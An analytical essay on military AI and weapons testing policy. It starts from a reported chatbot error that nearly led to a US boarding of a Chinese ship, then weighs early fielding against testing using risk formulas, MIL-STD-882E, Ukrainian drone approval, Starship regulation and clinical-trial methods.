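During the Iran war, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to armed action. CNN reported the episode on 18 September 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the main details. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

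The analyst didn't notice, and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated that spring. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called it off.

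One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's opinion, but boarding a Chinese ship on a false charge would have been serious in any case. All four sources are anonymous, and the other accounts repeat CNN's. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command had not responded to AFP when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

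Testing before fielding could have caught part of this. Testers could have given the chatbot several thousand manifests and intercepts about ships with known cargoes, and counted how often it reported weapons parts that weren't there. They would also have learned whether it was inventing items that appeared in no document or reading too much into ordinary ones, such as an industrial pump, which matters because the two faults need different remedies.

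Analysts would still have needed to interpret the error rate carefully. Suppose the chatbot finds 95 per cent of real weapons cargoes and wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. If analysts run it on 10,000 ships and only one carries a weapons cargo, they can expect about ten false alarms and one true one. If they run it on 10,000 ships that are already under suspicion, and one in 100 carries a weapons cargo, they can expect about 95 true alarms and ten false ones. Analysts therefore can't tell from a test score alone whether most of the chatbot's alarms will be true. They also need to know how common weapons cargoes are among the ships they check.

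Testers could also have examined the second use of AI by giving the software draft findings that contained words such as "possibly" or "one unconfirmed source", having it produce finished reports, and counting how many of the warnings remained. In this case the familiar format apparently made the finding look like ordinary intelligence, but test planners can easily leave out formatting because it sounds harmless.

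No test could have controlled what the analyst chose to ask. A general chatbot will answer a question about a ship's cargo whether or not anyone has tested it on cargoes, so only rules of use can limit it to the uses it was tested for. A rule could require every report to state which parts came from AI and to link each claim to the original document. Another could forbid armed action on an AI finding until somebody has read the underlying intelligence, the check that eventually worked. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to those sources, similar errors had happened before.

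### Does a human check make up for thin testing?

The ship case is mixed evidence that human checking works. People stopped the operation, but they had already let the mistake through at least twice, when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and when the commanders who received the report acted on it. CNN didn't report whether the last review was a routine step or happened by luck, and if it was luck, the next false report may get through.

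Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. If each of three reviewers independently catches 70 per cent of false reports, only 2.7 per cent get past all three. If all three read the same polished page and none opens the original intercepts, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed, so nearly 30 per cent could get through.

Experiments suggest that professionals are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator with automated aids. All the pilots who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, though the other instruments showed no fire. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt personally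 accountable checked more and made fewer errors. When the researchers repeated the work with two-person crews in 2001, the bias persisted, and neither training about it nor on-screen prompts to verify helped.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a more recent experiment that used a national-security task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make new users worse at checking an AI's advice, although the study compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone.

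Neither experiment tested military analysts using a language model. Airline pilots also have good reason to act on a fire warning before checking it, while the analyst with the manifest presumably had more time. The experiments give reason to doubt that a human check works, but they can't show how often it would fail at a particular headquarters.

That rate matters more as models improve. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10 per cent of its reports and analysts catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 per cent of reports go out wrong. A better model is wrong in only 2 per cent of its reports, but analysts who seldom find a mistake look less carefully and catch only 30 per cent, so 1.4 per cent of reports go out wrong. The model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the share of reports that go out wrong falls by less than a third. These figures are invented, but Richard and colleagues review human-factors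 research showing that people pay less attention to monitoring as a system becomes more reliable, and recover less well when it fails.

The same research finds that explaining how a system reached its answer often helps, but sometimes makes people rely on the system more because the answer seems more plausible. A fluent paragraph about pumps and centrifuges might have reassured the analyst, while a link to the manifest would at least have provided something to compare with the answer.

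Armed forces can measure the human check directly. In an exercise, testers could mix 50 false reports with 450 true ones, without saying which are which, and give them to ordinary analysts at the pace of a real operation. They would count how many false reports the analysts stop and how many true ones they reject, since analysts could stop every false report by rejecting everything. A second group should do the same work without AI, for comparison. If analysts stop 45 of the 50 false reports, a ministry can tolerate a less accurate model than if they stop 15. A human check can therefore make up for some weakness in the software, provided that somebody has tested the check.

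### Switching models within weeks

The January 2026 strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their release. There is a good case for speed. Newer models are less likely to invent things, as The Maritime Executive points out, so an armed force that keeps using an old one is likely to get more false answers. Stanley said that approval to operate a system on the Pentagon's networks can take up to 18 months, and a chatbot that waited that long would be badly out of date by the time it was fielded. In October 2026, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued against letting fear slow adoption, partly because opponents can use the new models in the meantime.

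One argument against replacing a model is that the new one may fail at tasks the old one handled, as Sheng and Lu found with updates to small language models. An agent's instructions, tools and blocking rules may also have been tuned to the old model's habits. Users adapt to those habits too, and an analyst who has learned that the old chatbot confuses similar ship names won't know what mistakes the new one tends to make. If an agent keeps its memory through the switch, the new model will also act on notes that the old model wrote.

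A model's error rate depends on the task, so public benchmark scores don't settle whether a unit should switch to a new model. A high score in mathematics or programming is a poor guide to how often the same model misreads a cargo manifest or drops a warning from a report. The unit needs both models' error rates on its own work, and the new model's should be lower. The unit can't make this comparison if the old model's error rate was never measured, which may be true of many tools that staff have built for themselves.

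Much of that comparison fits easily into 30 days. A computer can put thousands of stored questions to both models overnight, and a few specialists can spend a week reviewing the answers that changed. Trials with ordinary users take longer, because people need time to form habits, including the habit of not checking the model's answers. An office that drafts travel orders could therefore switch as soon as the overnight comparison looks good, while analysts who prepare targeting options could keep the old model until a group of their colleagues has worked with the new one.

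Army Cyber Command already varies its agents' freedom in a similar way. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command has been building agents for jobs such as data engineering and network analysis since April 2026, and that its staff decide task by task what an agent may do without review. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all the work, and that people check what the agents do and retrain them where needed. If the command replaces an agent's underlying model, staff should go back to reviewing the agent's work until the new version has its own record.

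## When is it right to field a system before testing is complete?

Troops waiting for a useful tool have to fight without it, and some die as a result. During the battle for Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, the Russian drone unit Rubikon worked out that most Ukrainian jammers covered the radio bands around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz, and began flying its drones at around 3 gigahertz instead. "We took a lot of casualties," a Ukrainian drone operator says in *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study by Columbia SIPA students for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. The operator's unit asked for help through Brave1, a government programme that connects Ukrainian units with weapon makers. Jammers covering a wider range of frequencies arrived within a month, and the study credits them with cancelling out Rubikon's advantage.

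Although this is one operator's account and includes no casualty figures, it shows the harm a delay can do. Another three months of trials might have exposed a fault in the new jammers, but Rubikon's drones would have kept getting through in the meantime.

### Comparing delay with faults

A ministry should field a system now if the benefit troops would gain while further testing ran exceeds the expected harm from the faults that testing would have removed. The harm includes anything that nobody can undo afterwards. If both sides are measured in lives, the ministry should field now when

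b × T > p × X

Here b is the number of lives the system would save each month, T is the number of months testing would take, p is the chance that the system has a serious fault the tests would reveal, and X is the number of people the fault would kill before units found and fixed it.

Suppose an interceptor would save three lives a month at a barracks under regular drone attack, and the remaining tests would take four months. Waiting would mean 12 more deaths. Testers estimate a 30 per cent chance of a fault that makes interceptors fall back on the base, which would kill two people a month for the five months needed to trace the cause. The expected harm from the fault is 0.3 × 10, or three deaths, so the ministry should field the interceptor now. At a base whose guns already stop most drones, the interceptor might save only one life every two months. Waiting would then mean two more deaths,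 fewer than the three expected from the fault, so the ministry should finish the tests.

Now suppose the possible fault would make the interceptor shoot down a transport helicopter with 45 people aboard. The expected harm is 0.3 × 45, or 13.5 lives, so the ministry should test first even at the base that needs the interceptor most. Fixing the fault quickly after the crash would not reduce this harm.

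The ministry should make this comparison separately for each remaining test. A one-day test in a heated chamber delays the interceptor by a day, which leads to about 0.1 more deaths at the first base. If the test has a one in ten chance of revealing a fault that would kill ten people, it saves one life on average, so the ministry should run it even if it skips the others. Testers can also keep working while a few units use the interceptor. They might then trace the first fault in two months instead of five, which would cut X from ten to four.

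The hardest number to estimate is how many lives the system would save. An untested interceptor may save nobody, and its maker has reason to be optimistic. A ministry therefore needs enough test results to show that the system does its basic job before it can argue that delay would lead to more deaths.

The argument is also weaker in peacetime, because early fielding saves lives only if a war starts before the tests would have ended. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected number of lives saved falls from 12 to 1.2. The expected harm may not fall nearly as much, because a fault in stored equipment can go undetected until a war starts. However, early fielding gives units time to train with new equipment before they have to fight with it.

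### A bomb and a rifle

In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Air Force had no bomb that could reach Iraq's deepest command bunkers. Engineers built a new type from surplus howitzer barrels in a few weeks. They dropped one on a desert range and fired another into thick concrete from a rocket sled, mainly to test whether the bomb could penetrate deeply enough. Aircraft then dropped two on a bunker near Baghdad. One missed and the other destroyed it. Fighting stopped the next day, so with even one more week of testing, the bomb would have come too late for that war. The Air Force had also built very few of them, which limited the damage an undiscovered fault could do.

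The M16 rifle in Vietnam is the best-known failure of early fielding. The Army wanted a light automatic rifle quickly and sent the M16 to its troops in large numbers in the mid-1960s. The Army had by then changed the cartridge powder, which made the rifle fire faster and left more residue. The chamber had no chrome lining to protect it from damp. Many soldiers had no cleaning kit, and some had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers died trying to clear them.

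Delay would have done some harm here too, since the older M14 was heavy and hard to control on automatic fire. But the M14 worked, and a few weeks of firing the M16 in wet, dirty conditions with the new powder would probably have exposed the problem. The M16 became a dependable rifle after the Army lined the chamber with chrome, changed other parts and issued cleaning kits, but soldiers had already suffered from its faults. In July 2025 the Pentagon's test office stopped overseeing operational tests of the first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. The Army can still test the new rifle without that oversight.

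### When is 85 per cent good enough?

A ministry deciding when to field a system will probably be choosing between one that works 85 per cent of the time now and one that works, say, 95 per cent of the time in four months. The right choice depends on what happens when the system fails. Anduril's argument for an "85 percent solution", as Chomsky reported, instead compares it with what the company calls an "unachievable 100 percent solution", a choice few ministries face.

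Take an expendable scout drone that completes 85 per cent of its missions. On average, its crew uses 1/0.85, or about 1.18, drones for each completed mission. If each costs $2,000, failures add about $350. A drone that completes 95 per cent of its missions would need 1.05, saving about $250 per completed mission. That is a poor reason to leave a platoon without scouts for four months. (The calculation assumes that the crew can simply launch another drone. If a jammer brought down the first, it may well bring down the second.)

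Software that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile would make about ten errors in 10,000 decisions if it were 99.9 per cent accurate, and about 1,500 if it were 85 per cent accurate. Some errors would let an enemy drone through, and others could start an attack on a friendly aircraft. If that aircraft were shot down, the crew couldn't correct the error by launching a spare.

The tolerable failure rate can be written as a formula. Let B be the value of one correct result and H the harm of one wrong result, in the same units. A system with a success rate of p does more good than harm if

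pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H)

If losing a scout drone does a tenth as much harm as a completed mission does good, the drone is worth using at any success rate above about 9 per cent. Classification software has to be right slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the time if a wrong classification does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good.

This formula leaves out any losses from not using the system. If tired sentries already make three mistakes in 1,000, software that makes one, with the same kinds of mistakes and in the same conditions, would be an improvement. Advocates of early fielding are right to insist on that comparison, but it requires someone to have measured how often the sentries make mistakes.

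### How the Pentagon's safety standard handles the remaining risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives American programmes a procedure for judging such risks. A team lists a system's hazards and grades each one by how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. A *catastrophic* accident could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A *critical* one could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, a *marginal* one could make someone miss a day of work, and a *negligible* one would do less harm than that. Each grade also covers a range of financial losses and environmental damage. The likelihood grades run from *frequent* to *improbable*, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million.

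| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Software needs an extra step because, under the standard, teams don't estimate its chance of failure from past data the way engineers do for hardware. Instead, the team combines the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

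Suppose a team is assessing an interceptor that might mistake a crewed friendly helicopter for a drone and ram it.

1. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic.
2. The team expects this to happen several times over the life of the fleet, which the standard calls "occasional". The table gives a High risk.
3. The interceptor attacks by itself and nobody can reliably stop it in time, so its software falls in the "autonomous" category, the highest of five levels of control.
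4. Autonomous software that could cause a catastrophe needs the most rigorous treatment. The team has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.
5. The team looks for ways to reduce the risk. The standard prefers removing a hazard by design to adding a safety device, and prefers a device to warnings or training. The team adds a separate device that blocks attacks in friendly air corridors, and tests show that it works. If a shootdown is now unlikely, but the team can still reasonably expect one over the life of the fleet, its probability is "remote" and the risk is Serious.
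6. Somebody has to accept that Serious risk formally before the interceptor endangers anyone, and a representative of the users, of equivalent rank, has to agree.

Separate acquisition policy, not the standard, sets the rank of the person who accepts the risk. It has long reserved High risks for a service's top acquisition official and Serious risks for the executive who oversees a group of programmes. A programme manager can accept the rest.

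Giving a human more control reduces the required work less than one might expect. Even if an operator has time to stop the interceptor through an independent safety mechanism, the software still needs the most rigorous treatment. If a person has to complete every attack command, the team can skip the code analysis only if the system also has redundant, independent protection against each hazard.

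The scout drone is much easier to approve. A crash in an empty field costs far less than $100,000, which counts as a negligible loss. Even if the drone crashes frequently, the risk is rated Medium and a programme manager can accept it. The interceptor's chance of a fatal mistake would have to be below about one in a million for it to get the same rating.

A programme can also field software before finishing the required work, including tests. If the work for the interceptor's software is incomplete, the team has to record a High risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or ask a senior official to formally accept that risk.

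The procedure has gaps. It records deaths that a system might cause but not deaths that might occur without it, so the person who accepts the risk has to consider those separately. It also rates both one death and 45 deaths as catastrophic. Analysing code reveals little about how a learned model will behave. According to a 2023 briefing at a conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard contained no guidance on AI and was under revision.

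### How Ukraine approves drones

Ukraine has based much of its weapons approval on the judgement that delay does more harm than faults. Drones account for nearly 85 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed at the front, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. Andrii Biletskyi says in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian military responds to commander's claim of no state-supplied FPV drones* that the 3rd Assault Brigade once went three months without receiving any FPV drones from the defence ministry. (The pilot of an FPV, or first-person-view, drone steers using its onboard camera.) Biletskyi was criticising the ministry and had reason to stress the shortage. Still, when few other weapons are available, even an unreliable drone can be worth having.

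A maker can seek approval through Brave1 or directly through a military unit. On the Brave1 route, experts first test products well behind the front, then match promising ones with suitable units. Columbia SIPA found that as few as a quarter of projects with Brave1 grants reach integration into the army. On the other route, a unit tests the drone with its maker and asks the ministry to include the drone in its needs, and a ministry commission then runs more tests, according to the Defence Procurement Agency.

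Formal approval, which Ukraine calls codification, takes at most ten days once the paperwork is complete, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. But a drone can reach the front long before it is approved. The ministry approved the UD-10 attack drone in August 2025, though troops had been using it since 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian UD-10 drone system codified for armed forces use* (2025).

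The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine approved 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 in the same months of 2025, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). The 2026 approvals included 565 Ukrainian drone systems, about twice as many as in the whole of 2024. The ministry says its approved models have proved themselves in rigorous tests. Ten days may be enough to confirm that a drone flies and matches its documents, but not to learn how well it works after a winter in a dugout.

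Much of that learning happens at the front. Units write reviews of what they buy, which other buyers can read, and Brave1 sends specialists to talk to soldiers. Units also earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on equipment in Brave1's online market, which usually delivers within seven days. Columbia SIPA reports that makers can send updated equipment back to the front within days. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, the ministry now gives 80 per cent of its drone funding to the systems that do best in battlefield data and 20 per cent to new technology.

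The strike data are less informative than they look. Videos of confirmed strikes show successes, but nobody can calculate a success rate without counting the drones that never reached their targets. The best 50 of about 400 participating units also account for around 70 per cent of recorded strikes, so a drone may rank highly because skilled crews prefer it. Brave1 is also only part of the system. Columbia SIPA found that units still buy most of their equipment independently and often rebuild what they receive in their own workshops.

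Some of that rebuilding is repair. In September 2025 Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who now advises the defence minister, claimed that up to 60 per cent of the FPV drones ordered by the state were unusable or needed reworking, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking* (2025). The procurement agency maintained that quality was high. Sternenko's figure is hard to interpret because it combines useless drones with ones that a workshop can fix, but soldiers quoted in LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025) also described spending their own money on state-supplied drones. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, has called poor warheads on strike drones a systemic problem, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*.

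Testing alone wouldn't solve all this. Sternenko partly blamed deliveries that took one to six months, and by the time a drone arrives, the enemy may have learned to jam its frequency. Other faults arise in the factory after a design has passed its tests, and checking each batch would catch many of them. But in March 2026 the government relaxed that check. It can now buy drones based on the maker's own quality certificate, without further state oversight, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

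There appears to be no public count of soldiers or civilians hurt by faulty Ukrainian drones, so outsiders can't put numbers on the comparison between fielding early and waiting. Early fielding is probably right for cheap drones that attack trenches, since a dud usually means losing little more than the drone and a chance to hit the target. The FP-2 is harder to judge because it carries a 100-kilogram warhead, and Ukraine has used it against a command post in an occupied city, where a fault could bring it down on a block of flats.

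### Who gains, and who bears the risk?

Critics of early fielding worry that an emergency exception will outlast the emergency, and Ukraine gives them some evidence. Until March 2026, a maker that wanted approval for a new weapon needed the state to confirm an urgent need for it. A reform then removed that condition, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. This may be sensible during a war, but an approval that doesn't depend on urgency won't lapse when the urgency ends. A ministry can guard against this by giving each early approval an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify it again.

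Makers also gain from early sales, whether or not the product works. Ukraine's security service alleges that one company won a contract for 1,000 FPV drones, fitted them with poor cameras and transmitters, and stole almost a third of the money. The mayor whose town bought the drones denies that they were substandard and has produced video of them working at the front, according to 112.ua's *Everyone praised them*.

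Supporters of the Ukrainian system reply that competition and public reviews punish bad products faster than inspectors could, and that makers now bear full responsibility for quality. That responsibility does little if the state doesn't enforce it. Komersant Ukrainian's *Problems with drone procurement* reported that auditors found breaches of procurement law in more than half of the state's contracts for Ukrainian-made drones and other unmanned systems between January 2024 and June 2025, and that officials didn't always penalise companies that failed to deliver. Who says the need is urgent also matters. The request at Pokrovsk came from a unit that was losing people, which is better evidence of urgency than a sales presentation.

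Civilians are in the weakest position. Soldiers' commanders can refuse a system or restrict its use, and the American standard gives users a formal say before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. Civilians near the fighting have no such representative. They may benefit from early fielding, for example if an interceptor protects their city, but the interceptor may also fall on them.

In September 2023 the Pentagon added civilian harm to the standard's definitions and to the requirements that programmes should consider. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the change to a plan to seek features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch. Engineers now have a reason to think about civilians early, but none of the changes Hales lists makes anyone responsible for accepting a risk on civilians' behalf.

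Adding up lives can hide the fact that the people put at risk may not be the people who benefit. If early fielding would save 12 soldiers and kill three civilians, the inequality favours fielding now, although the three civilians gain nothing from it. A ministry could therefore also require that the new system endanger civilians no more than the weapons it replaces. This would sometimes delay a system that would have saved more lives overall, which a country fighting for survival might not accept. But it would stop a ministry from justifying extra risk to civilians solely by the benefits to its own troops.

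## What evidence separates acceptable iteration from unsafe fielding?

A count of failures can't by itself separate acceptable iteration from unsafe fielding. Suppose one team crashes ten drones on a closed range, traces the cause of every crash and scraps the version that crashed. Another team crashes one drone, can't explain why, and ships the same version to a brigade. The second team's programme is more dangerous even though it had fewer crashes. A team can also lower its count by flying less or choosing easier flights. Dividing failures by trials helps, but the resulting rate still doesn't show who was nearby, whether engineers found the cause, or what the soldiers receiving the drone know about it.

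### Nine questions

The list below is a synthesis and does not appear in any published standard. It draws mostly on the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's 2024 manual on operational tests of AI, and the study of AI agents by Richard and colleagues.

1. *Did the failure stay inside the test area, and did the system stop safely?* It is a good sign if the wreckage fell where planners had cleared the ground, and if the machine landed, idled or cut its motor as designed. It is a bad sign if somebody had to chase the machine, or if it stopped only because it hit something. The Department of Defense recommends *runtime assurance*, a monitor that can put the system into a fail-safe condition. Testers can then try riskier behaviour, although it is hard to define the boundary at which the monitor should step in. If a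 drone crashes on an empty range because its monitor didn't react, nobody gets hurt, but the safety device has still failed.

2. *Did anyone foresee this kind of failure?* The best evidence is a hazard list, dated before the test, that names the failure and the precaution against it. If nobody had thought of it, the team understands its system less well than it believed, and more surprises are likely. The guidebook describes an uncrewed aircraft with a neural network at the controls. It had already been through the mandatory safety reviews when a team of experts looked for further hazards before the flight tests. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a person might itself be unsafe. A surprise doesn't discredit a programme, but other teams should learn from it. GAO's *Artificial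 Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon was not yet systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

3. *Did engineers prove the cause by reproducing the fault?* Ideally they can make the failure happen again by recreating the suspected cause, and prevent it by removing that cause. An explanation that merely fits the wreckage is much weaker. The guidebook asks for failure reports that give the cause and any steps needed to reproduce it. It also suggests recording what autonomous software perceived and decided, so that engineers can tell a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. For AI agents, Richard and colleagues describe recording every outside response an agent received, then replaying the run with one thing changed. This reproduces only what the recorder captured. Waiting for a rare fault to return is seldom practical. If it affects one flight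 in 50, engineers need 149 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

4. *Did the fix survive a repeat of the failed test, and of the tests the system had passed before?* The guidebook advises teams to add failure cases to their regression tests, so that a fault fixed in March doesn't return unnoticed in June. If a company announces a fix and reports only that the next flight went well, this question is still open.

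5. *Is the failure rate falling for the version that units will receive?* The guidebook suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. Looking only at the total can mislead. If failures per 100 hours fall from 20 to ten while losses of control rise from one to three, the drone has probably become more dangerous.

6. *Did the test conditions match the intended use?* For learned software, the Department of Defense's manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how closely they resemble the place where forces will use the system. The comparison should include combinations of conditions, such as dusk and dust together.

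7. *Did someone without a stake judge the result?* The person who scores a test should neither sell the system nor answer for its schedule, and should have the raw data. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, warn that a flashy demonstration or a glowing contractor report can make a system look ready, and that independent tests have repeatedly exposed flaws others missed. They used to run the Pentagon's test office, so they aren't neutral about its value either.

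8. *Did users know the limits?* The manual calls for a *model card*, a short document that sets out what a model is for, how well it scored and where it falls short. It also tells testers to evaluate the instructions that users receive. A harder check is to ask a crew when they would stop trusting the drone, then compare their answers with the test results. Schmidt and Guertin argue that commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose quirks they don't know, so cutting tests can slow down the adoption of new technology.

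9. *Did anyone set stopping rules in advance?* The guidebook advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Officials who decide after the third crash how many crashes are too many will be tempted to say four. CNAS supports revising measures as a project goes on, because technical scores may not track performance in the field. That is compatible with stopping rules if teams revise their measures between tests, and not in response to a result they dislike.

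Containing a failure, reproducing it and retesting the fix are signs that a team is iterating well, but whether the product is ready depends more on its failure rate, the test conditions and what users know. A company can therefore run an excellent test programme for a system that isn't ready to field. The answers also shouldn't be added into a score, because one bad answer can outweigh eight good ones. For example, an interceptor that turned towards its own base shouldn't be sent to a base if nobody can explain why it turned.

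### Starship and the aviation regulator

Anduril's essay compares a bad day on its test range to a Starship rocket exploding. SpaceX has lost many Starships, but it can't decide alone when to launch the next one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States and can ground a rocket after a failure.

The FAA's involvement starts before the flight, when applicants for a licence must submit a plan for reporting, responding to and investigating a mishap. In guidance on these plans, the FAA (2021) defines a root cause as an event or condition, "primarily associated with organizational factors", whose removal would have prevented the mishap. An inquiry that followed this definition would look beyond "an operator sent the wrong message" for organizational causes.

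SpaceX can also tell the FAA which failures it expects. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Test-induced damage*, damage that an operator and the agency agreed on beforehand doesn't count as a mishap if it seriously injures nobody and meets other conditions. The FAA approved several such exceptions for Starship's Flight 9 in May 2025. Those for the booster, the rocket's first stage, included poor engine starts during the landing burn and a hard impact with the water, according to Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*. SpaceX lost both stages. The FAA decided that the exceptions covered the loss of the booster and ordered an investigation of the upper stage only, according to *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap*.

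On Flight 12, in May 2026, the booster couldn't relight all its engines and hit the sea hard. This time the FAA declared a mishap. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) lists some possible grounds, including hazardous debris outside the planned area, the malfunction of a safety-critical system and failure to complete a launch as planned. SpaceX led the investigation, but the FAA said it would take part in every step and approve the final report, including any repairs. The FAA closed the review 52 days after the flight, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026).

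SpaceX can fail repeatedly, but after a mishap it can't fly again until the FAA agrees. The FAA must find that nothing related to the mishap affects public safety, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as 'mishap'*. It doesn't have to find that the rocket is likely to work. SpaceX can also ask to fly before an investigation ends if it has taken preventive measures and the mishap didn't endanger the public, according to Fortune's *U.S. grounds SpaceX's Starship rocket after part of it exploded* (2025). The FAA cleared Flight 8 in this way before SpaceX had finished its inquiry into Flight 7, Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* notes. By then SpaceX had identified 11 corrective actions, according to FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion*, but Flight 8 also failed.

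The FAA's system has also protected the public less well than its rules suggest. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that the FAA accepted some risk to airline passengers when it let SpaceX test over busy airspace. After one explosion, an airliner with 283 passengers ran low on fuel and had to cross a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA did not suspend the licence. Outsiders can't easily check the agency's judgement, either. *SpaceX can't launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (The Texas Tribune, 2023) reports that after Starship's first flight in 2023, the FAA identified more than 60 corrective actions but withheld the full report because it contained proprietary data.

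A similar rule for weapons would be useful because someone outside the company would have to accept an explanation of a crash before the next flight. But an interceptor that missed every drone could still satisfy the rule if it fell harmlessly into a field. Nobody rides on Starship's test flights, and a satellite owner who dislikes the rocket's record can buy a launch elsewhere, but Defense Tech Signals points out that soldiers can't choose alternatives.

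The comparison helps Anduril in one respect, because it shows that an early order isn't reckless in itself. NASA ordered a lunar lander based on Starship in 2021, two years before the rocket's first full flight. But NASA also required SpaceX to land one on the Moon without a crew before astronauts use the lander.

### Clinical trials

Medical regulators require approval before each wider use of a new drug, without waiting for an accident. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 involves hundreds or thousands, normally assigned at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. After approval, in phase 4, companies and regulators look for harms too rare to have shown up earlier. Researchers may test an unproven treatment on people who consent if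 an ethics committee agrees, but they may not move to a larger group until the smaller group's results support it. The regulator can halt a trial that looks too dangerous.

A ministry could widen a drone's operating envelope in small steps, much as doctors look for the right dose of a cancer drug. Under one common rule, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more get the same dose, and doctors go higher only if none of those three has a severe reaction. Two severe reactions at the same dose end the increase. A dose that severely harms one patient in ten passes 91 per cent of the time, and a dose that severely harms half of them passes 17 per cent of the time. If the ministry applied this rule with three flights at a time at each wind speed, it would quickly learn which winds are far too strong, but about one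 time in six it would also approve a wind that brings down half the drones.

In a 2006 drug trial in London, doctors gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 only minutes apart, and all six ended up in intensive care. Later guidance favoured treating one person first and waiting before treating the next. A commander who gives a new drone to 12 platoons on the same morning takes the same kind of risk, because a fault could affect all of them before anyone notices it.

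A ministry that checks battlefield data every week needs a rule that accounts for repeated looks before it announces that a drone works, because each look is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Large drug trials often have such a rule for the independent committee that monitors results and can recommend ending the trial early. With a 5 per cent threshold and five evenly spaced looks, a drug that does nothing will appear to make a difference at some point about 14 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at the early looks. Under one widely used scheme, the committee recommends stopping at the first of five looks only if chance would produce such an extreme result no more than about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold is about four in 100.

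Comparison groups also help testers catch plausible assumptions that are wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers tested the drugs in a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Irregular heartbeats were easy to measure, like a recogniser's score on test pictures, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent deaths.

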